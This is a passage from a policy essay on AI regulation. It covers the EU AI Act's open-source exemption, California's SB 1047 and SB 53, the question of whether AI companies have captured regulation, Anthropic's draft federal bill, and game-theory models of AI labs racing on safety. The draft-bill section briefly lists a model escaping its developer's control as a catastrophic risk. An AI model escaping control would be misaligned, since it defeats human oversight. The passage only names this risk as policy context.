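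Legislators reasoned that open developers already publish much of what the documentation would contain. They kept the duties to summarize training data and adopt a copyright policy because, as *Recital 104* of the EU AI Act explains, published weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. Neither duty depends on controlling the model after release, so open developers can perform both as easily as closed ones.

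The training summary may even reduce a disadvantage of openness, because every developer must provide one. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers who publish their data risk lawsuits that rivals avoid by keeping theirs secret. For example, Stability AI, an image-model company, was sued over its use of public datasets.

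The Act does not define "open source", as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) noted, so the details come from guidelines by the European Commission (2025). The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms, and it may forbid narrowly defined dangerous uses. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission.

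Charging money can also end the exemption. Recital 103 of the EU AI Act excludes models that developers sell or "otherwise" monetise, including through technical support or a software platform. Read literally, that would exclude Alibaba's Qwen models, which people can download but which Alibaba charges for running on its own cloud. Under the European Commission's more lenient guidelines, paid services end the exemption only if people cannot get or use the model without them, so Alibaba can charge for hosting and keep the exemption.

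A developer loses the exemption if it offers a model free to academics and sells licences to businesses. The French start-up Mistral has released some of its models on these terms. The rule therefore suits a large cloud company, which can earn money from hosting, better than a start-up that has only its model to sell.

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open developers then have the same obligations as closed ones. An open developer that crosses the threshold therefore takes on documentation duties at the same time as testing and security duties, whereas a closed developer already had the documentation duties. For a small developer below the threshold, the exemption saves at most part of the one salary assumed in the earlier cost example.

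### What a developer cannot do after release

The table shows how an open developer's loss of control after release affects duties in AI laws and proposals. It builds on the differences between open and closed models listed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024).

| Task | Closed developer | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | Can check usage records | Needs help from the companies that host the model |
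| Stop an abusive user | Closes the account | Cannot |
| Withdraw a dangerous model | Switches it off | Can remove its own download page, but copies remain |
| Correct a fault | Replaces the model for everyone | Publishes a new version that users may ignore |
| Mark output as artificial | Adds the mark before sending the output | Builds in a mark that users may be able to remove |
| Protect the weights from theft | For as long as it keeps the model | Only until release |

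Some of these duties are already law in Europe. The Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to recall it, and providers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents. An open developer would learn of most incidents from users or the press. The duty to mark generated content also covers open-source systems, but Bommasani and colleagues reported that watermarks in text did not survive further training.

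The contrast is less sharp than the table suggests. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune their models, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can remove safeguards that way too. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can see what models their customers run and could cooperate with the developers.

### The ban on intimate images

The EU's 2026 ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images also covers open releases, for good reason. Bommasani and colleagues were sceptical of most claims about the dangers of open models, but accepted that open image generators had made such pictures much easier to produce. They added that compute thresholds would miss these models, which take far less computation to train than large language models.

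A provider whose system has another purpose breaks the ban only if the system can produce the images "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. If a company publishes an image model with a filter that checks each picture, but users can switch off the filter by deleting one line of code, the company also needs a safeguard inside the model, such as training data without nudity. If users would have to retrain the model on thousands of explicit pictures to produce the images, the company has probably not broken the ban.

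Many cases fall between these two. For example, people share small add-on files that teach an image model a new style or a particular face, and these take minutes to install. The European Union did not settle whether installing one is a significant modification.

Recital 12 of the amending regulation is easier on open providers because it ties corrective measures to how the provider released the system. Providers that keep control of a system, for example through a website, may have to track and report misuse, while an open developer could presumably replace the faulty version on its download page without pursuing copies. But the article requires safeguards to correct reported misuse and does not mention the release strategy, so a court would have to base this leniency on the word "reasonable".

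The ban on use applies only to deployers, who use AI professionally, so criminal law has to deal with people who make such images at home. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and researchers, notes that policymakers often overlook the companies between developers and users. These include hosting services and firms that adapt models, and both can help prevent harm.

### The dispute over SB 1047

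California came close to passing much stricter rules for developers of open models. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes what the March version would have required of developers.

Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. This included abilities that would appear only after outside experts modified the model. A developer that could not rule them out needed a "kill switch" to shut the model down and safeguards against other people building harmful models from it. Closed developers could control who modified their models, but open developers would have had to vouch for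 models that anyone could modify.

Start-ups called the kill switch a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which build or support open models, also objected, arguing in a letter published by Mozilla (2024) that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. House Science Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that California could not stop people from releasing the same derivatives in another state.

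Wiener and his colleagues changed the bill before the legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer", so an open developer would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. It required "reasonable care" instead of the "reasonable assurance" that Mozilla had criticised. It also made anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, responsible for the result.

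The bill would therefore not have banned open models, but it would have made releasing them riskier. Developers could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause mass casualties or similar harm. They would also have had to test what modifications could do and take reasonable care that harms could be traced to the model. Tracing would have been hard for open developers, although the bill required it only as far as reasonably possible.

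Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner attributes the veto to concerns about which models the bill covered. Newsom objected that a law aimed at the most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, so the effect on open developers was not his main stated reason.

SB 53, the law that California passed a year later, dropped the shutdown duty, the responsibility for derivatives and the rule against releasing unreasonably risky models, leaving mainly duties to publish and report. Even its security provisions refer to "unreleased" weights, so an open developer can comply with nearly all of it as easily as a closed one. The drawback is that California has no rule requiring developers, open or closed, to hold back a dangerous model.

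### Is a heavier burden justified?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that rules which treat all developers alike can still burden open ones more. Their main example is liability for what people do with a model. A closed developer can limit such harm by controlling how customers use its model, and some closed developers are confident enough to cover copyright claims against their customers. An open developer would be liable for harm that it could not prevent, and it usually has less money than the largest AI companies, most of which are closed. They also thought there was limited evidence of marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds compared with a closed model or a search engine.

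The reply is that a developer who cannot correct a mistake later should take more care beforehand. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists thorough risk assessment, testing and "maintaining their ability to limit harms" after release among the ways developers can show due care. Developers who release a model openly give up most of that ability.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability that the usual tests miss, and that misuse would cause 10 million euros of harm a month. A closed developer notices after two months and switches the model off, so the harm is 20 million euros and the expected harm is 200,000. Copies of an open model stay in use for three years, so the harm is 360 million and the expected harm is 3.6 million. Suppose also that an extra round of testing costs 500,000 euros and halves the risk. It would prevent 100,000 euros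 of expected harm from the closed model and 1.8 million from the open one, so a sensible regulator would require it only of the open developer.

This is a strong argument for more testing before an open release, because open developers can do that testing, but it doesn't justify duties that nobody can perform, such as recalling every copy. It also depends on marginal risk. If an equally capable open model is already available, releasing another adds little harm, so the extra testing is worth much less. Bommasani and colleagues were writing in 2023 about models such as Llama 2. Open models have become far more capable since, so their judgement of the evidence cannot settle the question for today's models.

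Someone still has to be responsible for modified models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers regulating the companies that modify models, because the original developers are unlikely to foresee every modification, but this would greatly widen the scope of regulation. Many of those companies are small, so relieving open developers of this responsibility could shift the burden to start-ups that build on their models.

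### Do developers keep open models out of Europe?

At least two large companies have withheld open models from the EU. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next Llama models there if they could handle images as well as text. Its Llama 3.2 licence that September denied people living in the EU and companies based there the rights to those models, and the Llama 4 licence did the same in 2025. Democrats on the House Science Committee cited Meta's decision as a warning of what SB 1047 might cause.

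Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, but the AI Act was probably not the main reason. In the same month, Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although it was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The dispute at the time was over data protection, as the Irish regulator had asked Meta in June to delay training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta planned to release the image models in Britain, whose data protection law is almost the same as the EU's, so it seems to have feared how EU regulators would interpret the law more than the law's wording.

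The Chinese company Tencent went further and excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its video model, HunyuanVideo. Tencent did not state a reason in the licence. The AI Act alone can't explain why it excluded Britain and South Korea, which suggests that Tencent had wider worries about privacy, copyright or faked videos.

These exclusions can hurt small European firms more than the developers who impose them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the European market, the second company counts as the model's provider. It would have to provide documentation and a training summary for a model it did not train, and would probably lack the information to write them. Meta's licence also let Europeans use products that other companies had built on the excluded models, so an American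 start-up could sell a product in Europe that a European start-up had no right to build.

### Who leads in open models, and why companies open them

Bommasani and colleagues were thinking partly of non-profits and start-ups when they described open developers as short of resources. But some of the most important open developers today are very large companies, and the leaders are Chinese. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025, revised November 2026) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. That count measures how often developers adapt Qwen, not how many people use the results. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of its new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. OpenAI moved partly towards openness in August 2025, when it published the gpt-oss models under a permissive licence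 but kept its best models closed.

Meta's change applied worldwide, so European rules cannot fully explain it. Xu and colleagues offer a commercial explanation. In their economic model, an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to publish. A company that builds apps adapts the developer's AI model, and in a second period an entrant offers a rival. Publishing more makes the first AI model easier to adapt, but some of the published knowledge also makes the rival easier to adopt. The app company also gains experience with the first AI model, which gives it a reason to keep using it.

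The developer's best choice depends on how much that experience matters. If it matters little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If it matters more, the developer publishes less to make switching harder. If it matters a lot, the developer charges a low fee and goes back to publishing more, because a customer with so much experience will stay anyway.

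Requiring full openness can then backfire. Suppose a developer with a low fee and a partly open model benefits society by 100 in each of two periods. If a law forces it to publish everything, it can no longer keep the app company as a customer in the second period, so it raises its fee in the first. The app company adapts the model less, and first-period benefits fall to 80. Second-period benefits rise to 110 because the rival model is easier to adopt. The total falls from 200 to 190, which Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". If second-period benefits rose to 125 instead, the law would help. The trap can also disappear if the app company's experience carries over to the rival model.

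Qiu and colleagues (2025), whose work Xu's team discusses, model a situation closer to the AI Act. In their model, a regulator chooses a definition of open source and a penalty, and developers then decide how to release their models. The EU rewards full openness but no AI law requires it, and for most developers the reward is small compared with the commercial reasons for opening or closing a model.

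## Have large AI companies shaped the rules to their own advantage?

Companies lobbied over most of the rules described so far, including the EU's compute threshold, its exemption for open models and the postponement of its high-risk duties. Lobbying alone doesn't make these rules bad, because legislators can hardly write sensible rules about training runs without talking to the people who carry them out, and a company may ask for a rule that the public also needs. Distinguishing ordinary lobbying from regulatory capture requires some theory and then evidence about particular requests.

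### What economists mean by capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries often want to be regulated. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can keep out new competitors, which a company usually cannot lawfully do by itself. One of Stigler's examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let in any new major carriers since 1938. Dickinson adds that such rules last because the few firms that gain organise to keep them, while each member of the public loses too little to fight them.

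Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, that a company can profit from a rule that also raises its own costs. Suppose a large firm sells 1,000 software licences at 100 euros each, and each costs it 80. Its profit is 20,000 euros. Its small rivals have costs of 100 per licence, so they only break even, and competition among them sets the price. A new rule costs the large firm 3 euros per licence and the small firms 10. The rivals have to charge 110 to survive, so the large firm can charge 110 too. Even if it loses a tenth of its customers, its profit is

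(110 − 83) × 900 = 24,300 euros

The large firm gains 4,300 euros and its customers pay 10 euros more, but only if the rule also covers its rivals. If the law exempts small firms, the price stays at 100 euros and the large firm's profit falls to 17,000 euros. The theory therefore does not explain well why a company would lobby for a rule with a high size threshold, at least as far as start-ups are concerned.

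Capture can also mean rules that are too weak. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. Investigators found that its staff had taken meals and gifts from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports. All the oil companies benefited from this lax oversight, at the expense of workers and the coast, without needing to shut out a rival.

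*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture does not require gifts, and adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

### Three tests

Accusations of regulatory capture are easy to make, because almost every law benefits somebody. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars had made them on thin evidence. By its standard, an accuser should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less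 than it should.

For AI laws, their standard comes down to three questions:

- Did the company get what it asked for, and would legislators have done the same without it?
- Does the rule hurt the company's rivals more than the company? This matters for capture of Stigler's kind. A weakened rule can fail the public without hurting any rival.
- Is the public worse off than under the rule that legislators would otherwise have passed?

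The last question is the hardest, since people disagree about what AI law is for.

### What researchers have found about AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked 17 groups and individuals with expertise in AI policy what regulatory capture would look like in the United States. The interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

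Unlike Stigler, most of the interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, or would shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. The channel of influence they mentioned most was agenda-setting (15 interviews), which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence through academic research in 10.

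Most also thought that American policy on general-purpose AI was not yet captured. They said so in January and February 2024, before any state had passed a frontier AI law, so their judgement is now old. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models, which may partly explain why they worried more about lax rules than strict ones. The study is better evidence of how companies exert influence than of how much they achieve by it.

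Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture. They name the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Meta scientist Yann LeCun among those whose warnings seemed to serve their own interests. A company that wants no rules has an incentive to describe a competitor's proposals as an attempt to gain power.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. Dickinson accepts a version of this, which he attributes to government agencies lacking the expertise to regulate a new technology without asking the firms they regulate. He concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law of negligence. That would remove one opportunity for capture, but it would also suit companies that want to avoid AI-specific duties.

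*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of examples. It lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues' count of news stories can't establish how much capture there is, because it depends on what journalists cover. They describe the situation as an emergency but acknowledge that they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their categories are also broader than the Carpenter and Moss standard. One of the most frequent, evasion of existing law, includes contentious readings of copyright and privacy rules, but a company can break a privacy law without having influenced how it was written.

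### OpenAI in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a government agency that would license the most capable models. He also asked the senators not to burden start-ups and open-source developers. Critics saw the licence proposal as a clear example of Stigler's theory.

A month later the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had been asking for something different in Europe. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, the company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, and that the duties should depend on what people used the systems for. Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines.

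OpenAI got roughly what this paper asked for. The AI Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk, and a start-up that builds a hiring tool on one becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to pay for most of the compliance work. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared this transfer of duties. But the burden falls on OpenAI's customers rather than its rivals in model development, which get the same relief.

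The case for capture weakens on the other two questions. Many governments and companies shared OpenAI's view, and there is a reasonable argument for it, since a model that writes both poems and school reports is not high-risk in every use. Legislators also later added the chapter on general-purpose models, which left companies with models like GPT-4 with more duties than under the Commission's original proposal. The lobbying succeeded on one point, but the evidence doesn't show that this harmed the public.

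### The campaigns by European companies

The most effective resistance to those duties came from much smaller companies. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models (the large models on which other products are built) should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for this. Birhane and colleagues list Mistral as a case of the "revolving door" because Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become its adviser and a shareholder.

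The start-ups did not get their exemption. The compromise of December 2023 made the duties binding, but most models faced lighter duties, open models got relief, and the strictest duties applied only above a high compute threshold. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned industry attempts to raise that threshold and to widen the open-source exemption. If this was regulatory capture, it was by challengers, and it made entry easier. However, the interests of start-ups and large companies overlapped somewhat. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included an investment of 15 million euros.

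The campaign to delay the Act came closer to its goal. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused within days. But in November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and legislators later adopted the postponement. The companies had also asked for a pause in the general-purpose duties, but these began on time in August 2025.

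Birhane and colleagues cite the Commission's proposal to "simplify" the Act as evidence that it uncritically adopted industry's demands. The companies got most of what they wanted on high-risk systems, and people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait longer for protection. The wider exemption for older systems favours firms already selling systems over those that launch later, though the open letter asked only for a delay. But nobody has shown that the official reason for the delay, that the standards were late, was a pretext, and legislators might have postponed the duties even if no company had written a letter.

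### Who writes the standards?

The companies were partly responsible for the missing standards, because industry experts do much of the drafting. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee to write the standards for the AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members, 55% from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Membership takes time and often money, so a firm that can pay someone to attend meetings for two years has an advantage over a ten-person company or a patients' group.

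A standard can favour its authors without weakening the law. Suppose a committee has to define how to test a hiring tool for bias. One method needs data on 50,000 past applicants and the other works with 2,000. Both might satisfy the Act, and the committee could choose the first without any politician voting on it. A large vendor that already uses that method would then pay nothing extra, but a start-up could not obtain the data.

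A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models substitutes for standards until they exist. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* (2026), independent experts prepared it with the help of nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities, governments and civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers got dedicated workshops with the experts while others had far less access. Birhane and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and co-authors which found that successive drafts weakened the Code until its human rights protections were optional.

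Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that large companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules that bind them, CircleID reports. The companies that signed the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sit on a task force, chaired by the EU's AI Office, that helps to apply it consistently. Providers that have not signed must show the Commission by other means that they comply.

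Their worry is reasonable, since interpretation goes on for years after the press has lost interest. But a structure that makes capture possible does not prove that capture happened. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, someone would have to find a provision that changed at a company's request and left people less protected as a result. The best candidate is the weakening of the human rights provisions. The developers of these models did want a narrower Code, but the drafters also had a legal reason to concentrate on systemic risks, because the AI Act's strictest duties for these models address those risks.

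### The state laws and the White House's accusation

American companies have taken different sides on the state laws. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill's successor, SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025).

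Anthropic gave two reasons for supporting the law that bear on capture. It welcomed the exemption for start-ups, and it feared that without a law, competition would tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programmes. The company was also asking for rules it could easily meet. In describing how it complies, Anthropic wrote that the law formalises "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow".

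In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on social media of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue under $500 million and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

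Amodei had the better argument. A law that reserves its main duties and fines for large developers cannot raise small rivals' costs much. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was responsible for the state laws in general is also hard to accept. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that only a handful of the thousands of state AI bills each session are frontier safety bills. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, and venture capital does better when start-ups have fewer rules. His theory might work better for competition among the largest companies. A law that requires what Anthropic already does costs it almost nothing, while a large competitor that published less has to catch up. That cost is small for a company of this size, and the competitor chose to publish less.

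A company can also gain from a rule that it sincerely supports. The economist Bruce Yandle described the problem in 1983 using laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were closed. R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains how a law can attract both kinds of support, but not whether the law is good. It also fits SB 53 poorly, because the bootleggers profited from a law that closed their competitors' shops, and SB 53 doesn't shut down the large companies' competitors.

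There is a stronger case that companies kept the state laws weak. MultiState notes that mandatory outside audits, which advocates had pushed for, did not make it into the final California or New York law. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor removed the ban when she aligned the text with California's law. Technology companies had lobbied against the stricter bill. Birhane and colleagues mention a political fund, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among others, that promised tens of millions of dollars to support industry-friendly policies.

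If the ban would have prevented a disaster, removing it hurt the public, and New York would be an instance of weak capture, since the remaining law still does some good. But New York's governor could reasonably have wanted the same rules as California, where Newsom's veto had already shown what a governor might refuse to sign.

Companies' positions have continued to shift. OpenAI endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, although Illinois added audits, which the other two lacked. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic supports a further bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objects to its AI provisions and prefers a rule similar to Illinois's. Large developers do not act as a bloc, which makes it harder for any one of them to capture the regulatory process.

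### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal regulation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026), it would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. These thresholds cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald reported that Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law.

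On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and critics objected to it on safety grounds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court first. The bill would also override some state laws.

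Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with July's FRONTIER Act:

- Both require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- The court would give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that a blocking order did to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
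- Both would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Others besides Anthropic also object to overriding state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the same lawyer called another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best yet, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of how it treats state laws.

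Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language at the request of congressional offices. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to change it. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that even American workplace safety law lets officials obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer. He thinks a model that might cause irreversible harm should be taken offline before the case goes to court.

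Both sides have a point about the motive. Limits on the government's power to block models would help every large developer, especially the one with the most to sell. But officials had already acted against one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, in what Mowshowitz calls a terrible ad hoc fashion. Hashim thinks the draft reflects a company protecting itself from a capricious government. A firm in that position could want a judge involved without wanting weak safety rules, though that does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

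In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Amodei's defence that Anthropic has taken many steps that cost it money, such as adopting strict biological safeguards and delaying a model, and that it argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were expensive. They are evidence of sincerity, which makes it less likely that Anthropic set out to harm the public, but they don't show that its proposals are good. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's fears are genuine, but still objects to his influence over a slowdown because Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

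### Which cases meet the standard?

| Case | Did the companies get what they wanted? | Who gained an advantage? | Is the public worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the AI Act | On one main point | Model developers, over firms that build on their models | Disputed |
| Start-ups and foundation models | Partly | Small and open developers | Disputed |
| Postponing the high-risk duties | Mostly | Firms already selling, over later entrants | Probably, but standards were late |
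| SB 53 | Anthropic did, partly | Hardly anyone | No, compared with having no law |
| New York's rewritten bill | Largely | All large developers | Probably, if the ban would have worked |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not so far | All large developers | Not unless Congress passes it |

None of these cases fully meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. The postponement and the New York rewrite come closest, because in both the final rules moved towards what companies had asked for and away from protections that legislators had already approved. But there is no proof that the companies caused the change. Both cases also concern weaker rules, whereas politicians and investors most often allege the kind of capture Stigler described, in which large firms obtain strict rules to keep out small ones. That accusation has the least support here.

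Better records would help to settle the question. OpenAI's paper and Anthropic's draft became public because journalists obtained them, but most requests to officials never become public. Wei and colleagues recommend more transparency about contacts with industry, and more technical expertise in government so that officials rely less on the companies for advice. If legislators also published each draft with the comments they had received on it, outsiders could see which changes followed a company's request and which had other supporters.

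## How does unequal regulation affect competition on safety?

Rules that favour established firms could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how competition affects safety. If developers cut corners to beat each other, a law that keeps some of them out of the market may reduce the pressure to do so. If they win customers by being safer, the same law may remove the rivals who kept them careful. Researchers have modelled both possibilities, but there is much less evidence about how real companies behave.

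### Would fewer developers race less?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the classic race model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

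Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by being careless. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

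Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 0.5. A team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is low, but skill mostly decides the race when μ is high.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
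| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but the second row has an exception. Teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

The third row is probably closest to real AI companies, which publish test results for each new model but also keep some models to themselves. There, the leader's safety level depends only on its distance from the second-placed team, so removing a team that is far behind doesn't change it. Compliance costs tend to remove those trailing teams, so even in this model they might do little to make the race safer.

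The model also assumes that the first team to succeed takes everything and that precautions never help a team win. The first assumption fits a sudden leap to overwhelming power better than the current market, where several companies sell similar models and customers switch between them.

More recent models relax the first assumption, but their results still favour fewer racers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that consolidation improves welfare in some settings but not all.

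*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between laboratories that each choose how much of their own computing to put into making AI more capable. Arriving a year early multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize by 2.5, so rivals still have a real chance. Each laboratory gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the danger. In the main scenario, two laboratories put 11% of their computing into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three laboratories the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four or five they are 95% and 81%.

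These percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the real danger. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would spend half their computing on research. The finding that total risk rises with the number of laboratories is more robust than the percentages. It also held in every case calculated, from one to five laboratories, when Gan assumed that each extra laboratory brings its own fixed amount of danger.

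Even if entry barriers reduce racing by limiting the number of developers, current AI laws would barely change that number. A full compliance programme costing $10 million a year, the figure assumed earlier for a large developer, would not keep out a company that spends billions on computers. A licence that regulators could refuse, or a long wait for approval, might keep it out. The argument therefore applies to proposed laws, and hardly at all to those in force.

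### Are entrants safer or more reckless?

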